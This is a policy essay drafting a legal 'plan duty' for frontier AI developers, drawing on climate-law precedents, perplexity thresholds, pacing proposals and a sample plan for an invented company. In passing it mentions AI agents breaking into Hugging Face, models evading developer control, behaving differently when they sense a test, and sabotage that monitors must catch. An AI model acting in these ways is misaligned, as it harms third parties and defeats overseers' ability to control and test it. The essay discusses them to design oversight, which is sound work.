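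Parliament changed the trigger in 2024. The government now has to adopt new measures only if projections show, two years running, that Germany's total emissions from 2021 to 2030 will exceed the budget for those years. The sector figures remain as information, but exceeding one no longer triggers anything by itself.

The new version looks ahead, so the government can act before emissions exceed the budget, and a single cold winter is less likely to trigger the duty to act. It also lets the country cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. But a large cut in one sector can now hide a failure in another. In 2025 the council found that total emissions would probably just stay within the budget to 2030, so no duty to act arose, although transport and buildings were still well off track.

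Pooling makes sense for CO2 because a tonne from a car does the same damage as a tonne from a power station. AI safeguards can't be pooled this way, because excellent filters against biological misuse don't make up for poor protection of model weights. An average score would hide that weakness. A plan duty should therefore test each safeguard separately.

Waiting for a second year's confirmation would also be dangerous. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between one yearly assessment and the next. Where a drafter wants confirmation before a burdensome measure, it is safer to impose the restriction on the first warning and lift it if a second test shows the warning was false.

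### The Thames and adaptive pathways

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first adopted in 2012, protects London and the Thames estuary from tidal floods. Nobody knows how far the sea will rise by 2100, so the planners prepared several options, including an improved Thames Barrier and a new barrier further downstream. They worked out how much sea-level rise each option could withstand and how long it would take to build. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators, carries out an interim review every five years and a full review every ten, and brings decisions forward or delays them depending on the results.

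The basic calculation resembles the early-warning threshold for an AI safeguard:

decision level = highest level the present defence can handle − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a defence can cope with 90 cm of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 6 mm a year, it will rise 18 cm during those 30 years, so planners must commit to the replacement by the time the rise reaches 72 cm. If it rises 12 mm a year, they must commit by 54 cm. If the rise so far is 30 cm, the decision is due in 70 years at the slower rate and in 20 years at the faster one. The plan can contain both dates, and planners can tell from measurements which one applies.

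The calculation for AI divides by a growth factor instead of subtracting a distance, because AI capability has been growing exponentially and sea level has not. The same error in the forecast growth rate can therefore do more damage in an AI plan.

Such dates can change, as when the 2023 update of the Thames plan brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The update also called for a decision by 2040 on what should replace or improve the barrier, so that the replacement or upgrade can be working by 2070.

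In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues turned this way of planning into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first describe the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective. They call this an "adaptation tipping point", although it marks the failure of a policy and not a shift in the climate. They then estimate when that point might arrive under different scenarios. Next they draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, showing where each measure ends and which others they could switch to. They choose first steps that keep later options open, then decide which signs to monitor and what reading should prompt a change.

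A developer could draw such a map for misuse of a model. Filters might be enough up to one level of capability, access for vetted users only up to the next, and a hold beyond that. The map would show which choices close off later ones. For instance, a company that publishes its weights can never go back to restricting access. But the Thames planners have decades of warning from a gauge that everyone reads the same way. A developer has months at best and a less reliable gauge, so it must build more of its measures before the trigger is reached.

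### The EU code and two state laws

According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. The new rules mostly address this dilemma by requiring companies to write their own plans and review them regularly.

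The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company defines risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached, and outlines the safeguards each tier would need. The company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain its assumptions.

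California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards and decides when to update the document. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has a similar requirement after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

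| Clause | What it runs on |
|---|---|
| EU code: estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Calendar, but only as a forecast |
| EU code: safeguards for each risk tier | Capability |
| EU code: assessment of the framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | Calendar and events |
| EU code: updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions, or sooner if the case for their safety weakens | Calendar and events |
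| California: review of the framework at least once a year | Calendar |
| California: thresholds and matching safeguards, both chosen by the developer | Capability |
| California: report when the developer releases a new frontier model | Release |
| California: summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Calendar |
| Reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Event, followed by a deadline |

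The EU code comes closest to combining dated pathways with if-then commitments. It links a forecast date to a capability tier and a set of safeguards, which is nearly everything a combined plan needs, but it doesn't make the forecast a deadline. A company can estimate that it will reach the next tier in nine months, describe safeguards that take a year to build, and still have no obligation to start building them by a set date. A legislator could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the safeguards to be ready by the earliest date in the forecast range.

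The code contains a form of hold, since signatories commit to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. California's law has no general hold. It requires a company to keep the promises in its framework but lets the company decide what to promise. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

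Companies may respond to such laws by promising less in the legal document than elsewhere. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and treats this as a sign that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real". This can be reasonable, because breaking a promise in the legal document exposes a company to penalties. But it means that a law built on frameworks companies write themselves needs to set the minimum those frameworks must contain.

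### Perplexity as a shared measure

A rule for all developers also needs a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay dated 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, which OpenAI has long used to track pre-training.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure log-perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that it did not train on and averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token:

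log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. The table gives OpenAI's figures and the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) they imply for the correct token if the logarithm is natural.

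| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | At least 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

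Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the last of these ranges by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble. He does not say where the first limit should be or give a date for it, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

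This is an if-then commitment with an unusual trigger. Other thresholds are tied to a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, which developers test for. Pachocki's would stop developers at the point beyond which they don't know what the dangers are. He accepts that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. That is a weakness if the limit has to justify a particular safeguard, but less of a problem if the rule requires general protections, such as better monitoring, before anyone goes further.

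### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two developers can get different log-perplexities from equally good predictions because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose their models each predict the same 1,000-byte passage with a total loss of 200. If the first developer's system splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. If the second's splits it into 200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200 ÷ 200 = 1.0. A limit that applies below 0.9 would stop the first developer but not the second.

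Measuring the loss per byte of text solves this part of the problem. Both models in the example score 200 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits per byte. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure when Microsoft reported its own figure. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable only because OpenAI lent Microsoft its test data and both companies use the same tokens.

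The score also depends on the choice of test text. OpenAI's figures come from a snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. A model that has read a lot of similar code will score better than an equally capable model trained mainly on other material. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures. A regulator could run its own varied test set on every developer's models. It would have to keep the set secret and change it from time to time, because a developer that trained on the text would get a better score without a better model, and one that wanted to stay under a limit could avoid training on similar text.

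A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity measures pre-training and misses much of what developers do afterwards, including training a model to reason in steps. OpenAI's own graph, thezvi notes, shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers facing such a limit today could also shift effort from pre-training to later stages.

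Log-perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.97 removes about 5% of the remaining avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 20%. Pachocki expects small reductions near the floor to bring larger increases in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger increases between reviews.

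Perplexity still has two practical advantages over most tests. Developers have the figure during pre-training, before they know what a model can do, and a model cannot pass or fail by guessing that it is being tested, as it might in a test of behaviour. Perplexity would work best as one of several triggers, any of which could require a full assessment. thezvi suggests that even figures comparable only within one company would be useful at first, because they show how fast that company is moving.

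Even getting the figures may require a law. Anthropic had not published its own, and thezvi thinks securities rules could be part of the reason. The company had recently listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which any new figure might create legal risk. A legal duty to report the figures to a regulator would at least take the decision away from the company and ease some of its fear of saying too much.

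### OpenAI's call for agreed limits

Eight days after the essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would base industry standards on two principles, limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and allowing developers to pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds.

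The second principle is an ordinary if-then commitment applied to the whole industry. At the first threshold, the safeguard would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A drafter would still need a test for monitorability, which could involve planting known bad behaviour in a model and requiring the monitors to catch a stated share of it.

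The first principle is stranger because it would apply even if developers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman think that something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Like the 1.5°C limit in climate policy, it bounds the final state of the world. But nobody can convert "how capable relative to people" into a perplexity score in the way that climate scientists can convert a temperature into a carbon budget.

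OpenAI says that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. InfoCom observes that OpenAI doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the limits a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". The proposal so far gives a legislator a structure to fill in, but no number or date.

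### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his legislative outline a few hours earlier on the same day. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what he asks of companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it;
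- tests and audits by a government agency or a licensed third party, with power for the authorities to block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable;
- independent evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's;
- a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, which an agency could extend;
- safety and security standards for each level of capability, with power for the authorities to block training or deployment of a model whose developer does not meet them.

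The risk assessments and the last principle depend on events and capability. The waiting period combines a trigger with a time limit in a way that none of the earlier laws does, because it starts when capability rises and ends after a set time. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build another. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a model for safety and security research if it considers that safe.

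The slowdown from such a wait depends on how fast progress already is. Suppose each new generation brings one and a half doublings of capability, and work on the next generation stops completely during the wait.

| Time to develop one generation | Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 0.7 months | 1 month | 2.7 months |

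The 90-day wait would make each doubling take one and a half times as long for a developer that needs six months per generation. If AI shortened the work to one month, the wait would make each doubling take four times as long. The rule therefore restrains a developer most when machines are doing most of the research, which is when Amodei fears losing control. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also argue that its new model isn't "significantly" more capable, so the law needs to define how large an increase in capability triggers the wait.

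The fifth principle is close to OpenAI's second, but Amodei would let a public authority stop a developer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let the authority block models that are too capable for their safeguards, even if they present no imminent danger. A rule that required proof of imminent danger would often take effect too late, just as a levy triggered by visible climate damage would.

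Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the safety rules.

Some of his critics want a firmer limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would apply above a threshold, and no safeguard could lift it. thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that its assessments and audits would constrain companies, because a company could satisfy the wording of a required risk report while avoiding its purpose.

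The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that a different US framework relied on measures nobody has developed. Recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed tests, and that framework left a federal body to devise them later with the companies concerned. If Congress displaced state laws at once and the tests took years, neither the state nor the federal rules would work in the meantime. Amodei's federal minimum avoids the worst of this because state laws would stay in force. His fifth principle still needs thresholds that an agency can measure. A legislator should set a date for the agency to publish them and a provisional rule to apply until then.

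Anthropic's roadmap includes two policy papers that may give more detail, one on embedded evaluators (due on 15 December 2026) and one on the pace of development (due on 15 January 2027). Anthropic added both goals in the latest update to its log, on 19 October, so the log has no outcome for either. The company says that its existing policy framework focuses on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, and that speed itself could become an important risk.

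### Is a pace limit the AI version of an emissions pathway?

Before these essays, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to directly limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". Such a limit is a dated pathway in the strict sense. If the most capable model has a time horizon of 10 hours today and the agreed doubling time is eight months, no model may exceed 20 hours after eight months or 40 hours after sixteen.

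In form, this is AI's closest counterpart to an emissions pathway, since it sets a maximum level of a measured quantity for each date. It would also make the rest of a plan easier to keep. In the earlier example with a danger level of 40 hours, work on the safeguard had to start at 8.4 hours if capability doubled every four months, but could start at about 18 hours if capability doubled every eight months.

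The ceiling on an emissions pathway falls towards a level at which warming stops, but the ceiling in a pace limit keeps rising. It eventually reaches the dangerous level, and the company is then allowed to have a model at that level whether or not its safeguards work. A yearly rate delays this point but doesn't require anyone to use the extra time to improve safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 proposal drops the yearly rate and lets the limit rise only when safeguards improve. This deals with the problem, but the date of each rise is no longer predictable.

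A pace limit would also have to cover the size of each increase, as well as the level on each date. Otherwise, a company that stayed at 10 hours for sixteen months could then release a 40-hour model and remain within the limit, although its staff would face a fourfold increase at once. An emitter that saves part of its carbon budget for later does no comparable harm.

Competition weakens the comparison further. If one country cuts its emissions, the atmosphere contains less CO2 than it otherwise would, whatever other countries do, but if it slows its AI developers, others may reach the same capability first. Hot Air makes this argument about Chinese companies, which Amodei's proposed law would not bind. Amodei's answer is to tighten controls on chip exports and remote access to data centres, so that American developers have a long enough lead to use some of it for safety.

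AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary legal pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors would then need to check how the computers were being used, but wouldn't have to measure how capable the models were. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would hold pacing in reserve. It would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to redirect resources once they pass one.

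In a company's own plan, dated safeguard targets are a better counterpart to an emissions pathway than a pace limit, because the company can meet them without knowing what its rivals will do. A pace limit should be a separate, industry-wide rule that keeps capability from advancing too fast for the safeguard dates. If a regulator sets one, it should raise the capability ceiling on schedule only for developers that have met the safeguard targets due by then.

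## Drafting and enforcing one plan duty that contains both

A legislature could write one plan duty in two ways. It could add a general duty to company law, requiring every large company to plan for its gravest risks, including climate change and, if the company develops AI, dangerous capabilities. Or it could require only frontier AI developers to write a plan, which would contain both dated targets and if-then commitments.

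### A general duty or an AI duty

Some parts of a plan are the same whatever the risk. The board approves it, the company publishes it and reports progress, and an outside reviewer checks the report. Under a general duty, courts and auditors would gain experience with one set of rules, and a legislature could add the next risk without starting again. Some companies would owe both kinds of plan anyway, since an AI developer that runs large data centres also has emissions to cut.

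The most important parts of the two duties differ, however. A supervisor who can check whether a cement maker has ordered a new kiln may be unable to judge a biology test, and a hold has no obvious equivalent for a kiln. Drafters who want one text for both would be tempted to use wording vague enough to fit either, such as "best efforts". The two duties also suit different numbers of companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants frontier safety rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. A general duty would also tie AI safety to the politics of climate, and if Article 22 had contained an AI chapter, the EU might have deleted that chapter along with the rest.

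A separate AI duty can have exact thresholds and a specialist regulator. But it adds another law on top of the EU code and the state laws, and the next new risk will need yet another. It's still the better choice, because a vague duty would fail when a company has to stop. The legislature can take the rules on board approval and publication from its existing company law, and nine clauses would cover the rest.

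### Who the duty covers

> 1. This Act applies to any developer that has started to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any other developer whose model the regulator finds to be about as capable. It covers models that a developer uses only internally.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but under a capability threshold a company would have to run the tests to find out whether the law required it to run them. The clause therefore uses a compute threshold, set at ten times the EU's, and lets the regulator add developers that reach the same capability with less compute. The higher threshold spares smaller companies but leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

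Developers already treat compute as a legal category rather than a measure of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, relies on statutory compute thresholds, while its own Preparedness Framework does not.

### Dated duties

> 2. The plan must state the dates by which the developer will have (a) the staff and equipment to complete all required tests within ten working days, (b) security that withstands a realistic attempt to steal its model weights, and (c) monitoring of all internal use of its most capable models. The developer must achieve each result by its date. It must have the safeguards for each capability threshold ready by the earliest date on which one of its models could plausibly reach that threshold.

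Under a best-efforts duty, a regulator has to show that the company didn't try hard enough, which takes long enquiries into budgets and staffing. A duty to achieve a result is simpler to enforce but unfair if success depends on other people or on a scientific discovery. Testers and monitoring depend mostly on the developer's own money and hiring, so a duty to achieve a result is reasonable for them. The plan could instead list protection against the most capable states as a research goal on best-efforts terms.

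The hold should be a duty of result in every case, because a developer can always refrain from running the model, even if it cannot build a safeguard. A company that tries its best but misses a research goal would not break the law by doing so, though it still could not run the model.

"Earliest plausible" also needs a definition. It could mean the date by which there is a 10% chance that a model will have reached the threshold. The developer knows its own training plans best but gains time by forecasting a late date. The clause should therefore use the earlier of the developer's date and one calculated from a fast growth rate that the regulator publishes.

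The regulator can check these forecasts afterwards. If they are honest and independent of one another, about one capability in ten will arrive before its date, and the chance of four or more early arrivals out of ten is about 1%. But one technical advance can bring several capabilities forward together, so a high number of early arrivals is a reason to investigate, not proof of dishonesty.

### Thresholds and the duties they trigger

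> 3. For each listed danger, the regulator must set a capability threshold and the result the safeguards must achieve. Until it does, the developer's own thresholds apply, unless the regulator rejects them. The developer must calculate an early-warning threshold from its lead times and start work on the safeguards within seven days of a model reaching that threshold.

Companies know their models and can revise a threshold in days, but they gain from setting it high, and outsiders can't easily compare a dozen different definitions. A regulator can apply the same threshold to every company, but it works more slowly and depends on the companies for much of its information.

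Developers have accepted in principle that somebody else should set safety requirements and judge whether they are met. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Anthropic writes in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties determined which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate.

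The clause lets the developer set the early-warning threshold because the threshold depends on how fast that developer can build safeguards. A developer could justify starting late by claiming that its safeguards take less time to build than they do, so the regulator should compare the developer's past estimates with how long the work took.

### The hold

> 4. If a model reaches a capability threshold before the developer has achieved the matching safeguard result, the developer must immediately stop training, releasing and using that model. The developer may still test the model and develop safeguards for it in an isolated environment. The hold ends when an independent evaluator confirms to the regulator that the developer has achieved the result.

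The main alternative is a hold that starts only when a government orders it. Anthropic took that approach in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

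A high bar of this kind protects companies from arbitrary or political orders. But capability tests seldom show that somebody is about to misuse a model, so a regulator could have excellent evidence that a model helps novices build weapons and still be unable to prove that an attack is imminent. Amodei's outline six weeks later did not require proof of imminent danger.

An automatic hold will sometimes stop a safe model, so the developer should be able to appeal and get a decision within, say, 14 days. The hold should continue during the appeal, because a short delay is easier to remedy than the theft of a model.

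A legislature could also require a check before the most hazardous stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the company's September incident, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats the safety case as an aspiration, so a law could start with a simpler document and raise the standard later. A company that has to write its argument before a run may discover a missing safeguard while it is still easy to stop.

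### Moving dates forward

> 5. If new evidence makes the earliest plausible date earlier, the developer must, within 14 days, move the safeguard date to match. If it cannot finish the safeguard by the new date, it must publish what it will do to keep a model from reaching the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

An automatic rule for revising the date is better than a law that lets the company decide whether new evidence justifies a new one, provided that the regulator can correct a growth rate that turns out to be wrong. Letting the company decide would avoid upheaval every time a single test gives a surprising score, but it would leave the decision to people who have just learned that they are behind schedule.

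Postponing a date should take longer than bringing it forward. If later evidence suggests that a capability is further away, the developer could set a later date only at its next yearly review, because staff can't plan work around a deadline that keeps moving both ways.

A law can't make a six-month project finish in four months, so the second sentence of the clause requires the company to put more people on the work, use a simpler safeguard, or postpone the training run that would produce the capability.

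### Reviews and revisions

> 6. The developer must revise the plan every year and publish its progress every three months. It must also review the plan within 30 days of (a) a model reaching an early-warning threshold, (b) a serious safety incident, or (c) evidence that a test has understated what a model can do.

If the law required only yearly reviews, a company could leave its plan unchanged for eleven months after an incident. If reviews were required only after events, the company would decide whether an event had happened, and outsiders could not tell whether a year without a review meant that nothing had happened or that the company had neglected its duty. The 30-day limit has a precedent in Anthropic's promise to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those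 it has already analysed in public.

> 7. The developer must publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons 30 days before it moves a date later or makes any change that would allow something the plan prohibits. Once a model has reached an early-warning threshold, the developer also needs the regulator's approval for any such change that concerns that threshold.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. That promise depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't see. Clause 7 is instead based on a change's effect, so it also covers a narrower definition, a new scoring rule or a replacement target.

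A complete ban on weakening would be simpler still, but it would lock in mistakes and encourage companies to promise very little in their first plan. Requiring only publication may be too weak. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to publish changes, but it can do so on the day they take effect. The 30 days give employees, investors and the regulator time to object. Changes that strengthen the plan should take effect at once.

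### A sample plan

Suppose Larkfield AI, an invented developer, publishes this plan on 1 January 2028. The plan's scores are the 50% time horizons of Larkfield's best model. Under the regulator's fast growth rate, each score doubles every four months. Larkfield tests every month.

*Dated targets*

| Result | Due | How an evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| All required tests completed within ten working days | 1 February 2028 | Unannounced trial run |
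| Monitoring of 80% of internal use, then all of it | 1 March and 1 July 2028 | Comparison of monitoring logs with computing records |
| Outside attackers with an ordinary employee's access fail to copy the weights in four weeks | 1 June 2028 | The evaluator designs the exercise |

*Thresholds and safeguards*

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score today | 20 hours | 5 hours | 40 hours |
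| Capability threshold | 80 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| Lead time for the safeguard | 5 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Early-warning threshold | 28 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours (already passed) |
| Latest start of work | 1 April 2028 | 1 October 2028 | Started 1 October 2027 |
| Safeguard due | 1 September 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 September 2028 |
| Result that the safeguard must achieve | Filters stop 95% of expert attempts; only vetted defenders get full access | Filters stop 99% of expert attempts | Monitors catch 95% of sabotage that evaluators plant |

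*Rules*

- The chief safety officer starts a hold on the day a test shows that one is due. The chief executive cannot overrule it.
- If the tests cannot show that a score is below the threshold, Larkfield treats the model as having reached it.
- Larkfield publishes its progress on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2028, and revises the plan on 1 January 2029.

In the cyberattack column, going from 20 to 80 hours takes two doublings, or eight months, so a model could reach the threshold on 1 September. The safeguard takes five months to build and tests are up to one month apart, so the warning level is set six months of growth below the threshold, at 80 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 4), or about 28 hours. The model could reach that level on 1 March, and Larkfield would know by 1 April, just early enough to have the safeguard ready by 1 September.

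Suppose that on 1 February the regulator shortens the doubling time to three months. Counting from the January scores, the cyberattack and AI research dates move up to 1 July and the biology date moves up to 1 October. Larkfield has to start its cyber safeguard at once to finish in five months. Its AI research safeguard will still not be ready until September, two months late. Under clause 5, the company must publish how it will close that gap, perhaps by postponing its next large training run.

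The plan also depends on Larkfield's estimates of how long its safeguards will take. If its earlier safeguards took one and a half times as long as it had forecast, the regulator could treat the five-month estimate as seven and a half months. The cyber warning level would then fall to about 18 hours, which the model has already passed.

### Proof that a model reached a threshold

If Larkfield isn't monitoring all its internal use on 1 July, it has missed a date that anyone can look up. But if its model passes 80 hours in June and the company says nothing, outsiders won't notice, so the law has to make the company's silence detectable.

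> 8. The developer must notify the regulator before each required test and report the result within 72 hours. It must keep complete records of all capability tests, including abandoned ones, for five years. For the purpose of a hold, a model counts as having reached a threshold unless the records show that it has not.

Notification makes a test without a result as noticeable as a missed date. The record should contain the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, the time allowed, and the rule for scoring attempts to cheat. A company could still run tests privately first and register only those it expects to go well. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the register with the company's computing logs and repeating a sample of the tests.

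The developer should bear the burden of proof, because that burden decides what happens when the evidence is ambiguous, and the developer holds the evidence. It should have to show that the upper end of a reasonable estimate lies below the threshold. It cannot strictly prove that a model is safe, because no number of failed attempts shows that the model could never succeed.

It is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer during a hold, which is a precaution the developer can end by producing better evidence. A fine is a punishment, so the regulator should have to prove the breach. It will often be able to do so without establishing what the model could do, because failing to run a test, report a result or keep a record is also a breach.

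### Outside evaluators and employees

> 9. An evaluator appointed by the regulator must have continuous access to the developer's models, test records, monitoring systems and staff. The developer pays a fixed fee to the regulator, which pays the evaluator. The evaluator must report an undeclared threshold to the regulator within 72 hours of finding it.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results". The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The payment condition rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. That reason would largely disappear if the regulator chose and paid the evaluator.

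Few organisations can do these reviews so far. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar developers. According to the policy, no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a developer could encourage these organisations to form by committing to work with them. A legal duty would create demand for them across the industry.

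OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are an example of voluntary access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

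Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, are a useful draft for a legislator. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. That restriction may be acceptable for a public report, but it shouldn't apply to what an evaluator tells a regulator. A team that leaves after four months also can't report a threshold that a model reaches later.

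Employees may know about a missed threshold before any evaluator does. Anthropic's policy lets staff report anonymously, protects those who report from retaliation, and bars non-disparagement agreements that would keep people from raising safety concerns publicly. A plan duty should turn such promises into rights and let staff go directly to the regulator.

### Current powers and fines

The EU has the broadest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

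The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions and that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

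The authority needs ways to learn of incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Clause 8 provides for notices because a power to demand records is of limited use to an authority that doesn't know when to ask for them.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes this as adding verification of key disclosures to the model California and New York established. An auditor who checks disclosures can confirm that a company ran the tests it described. A plan duty should also require auditors to check whether the results were below the threshold.

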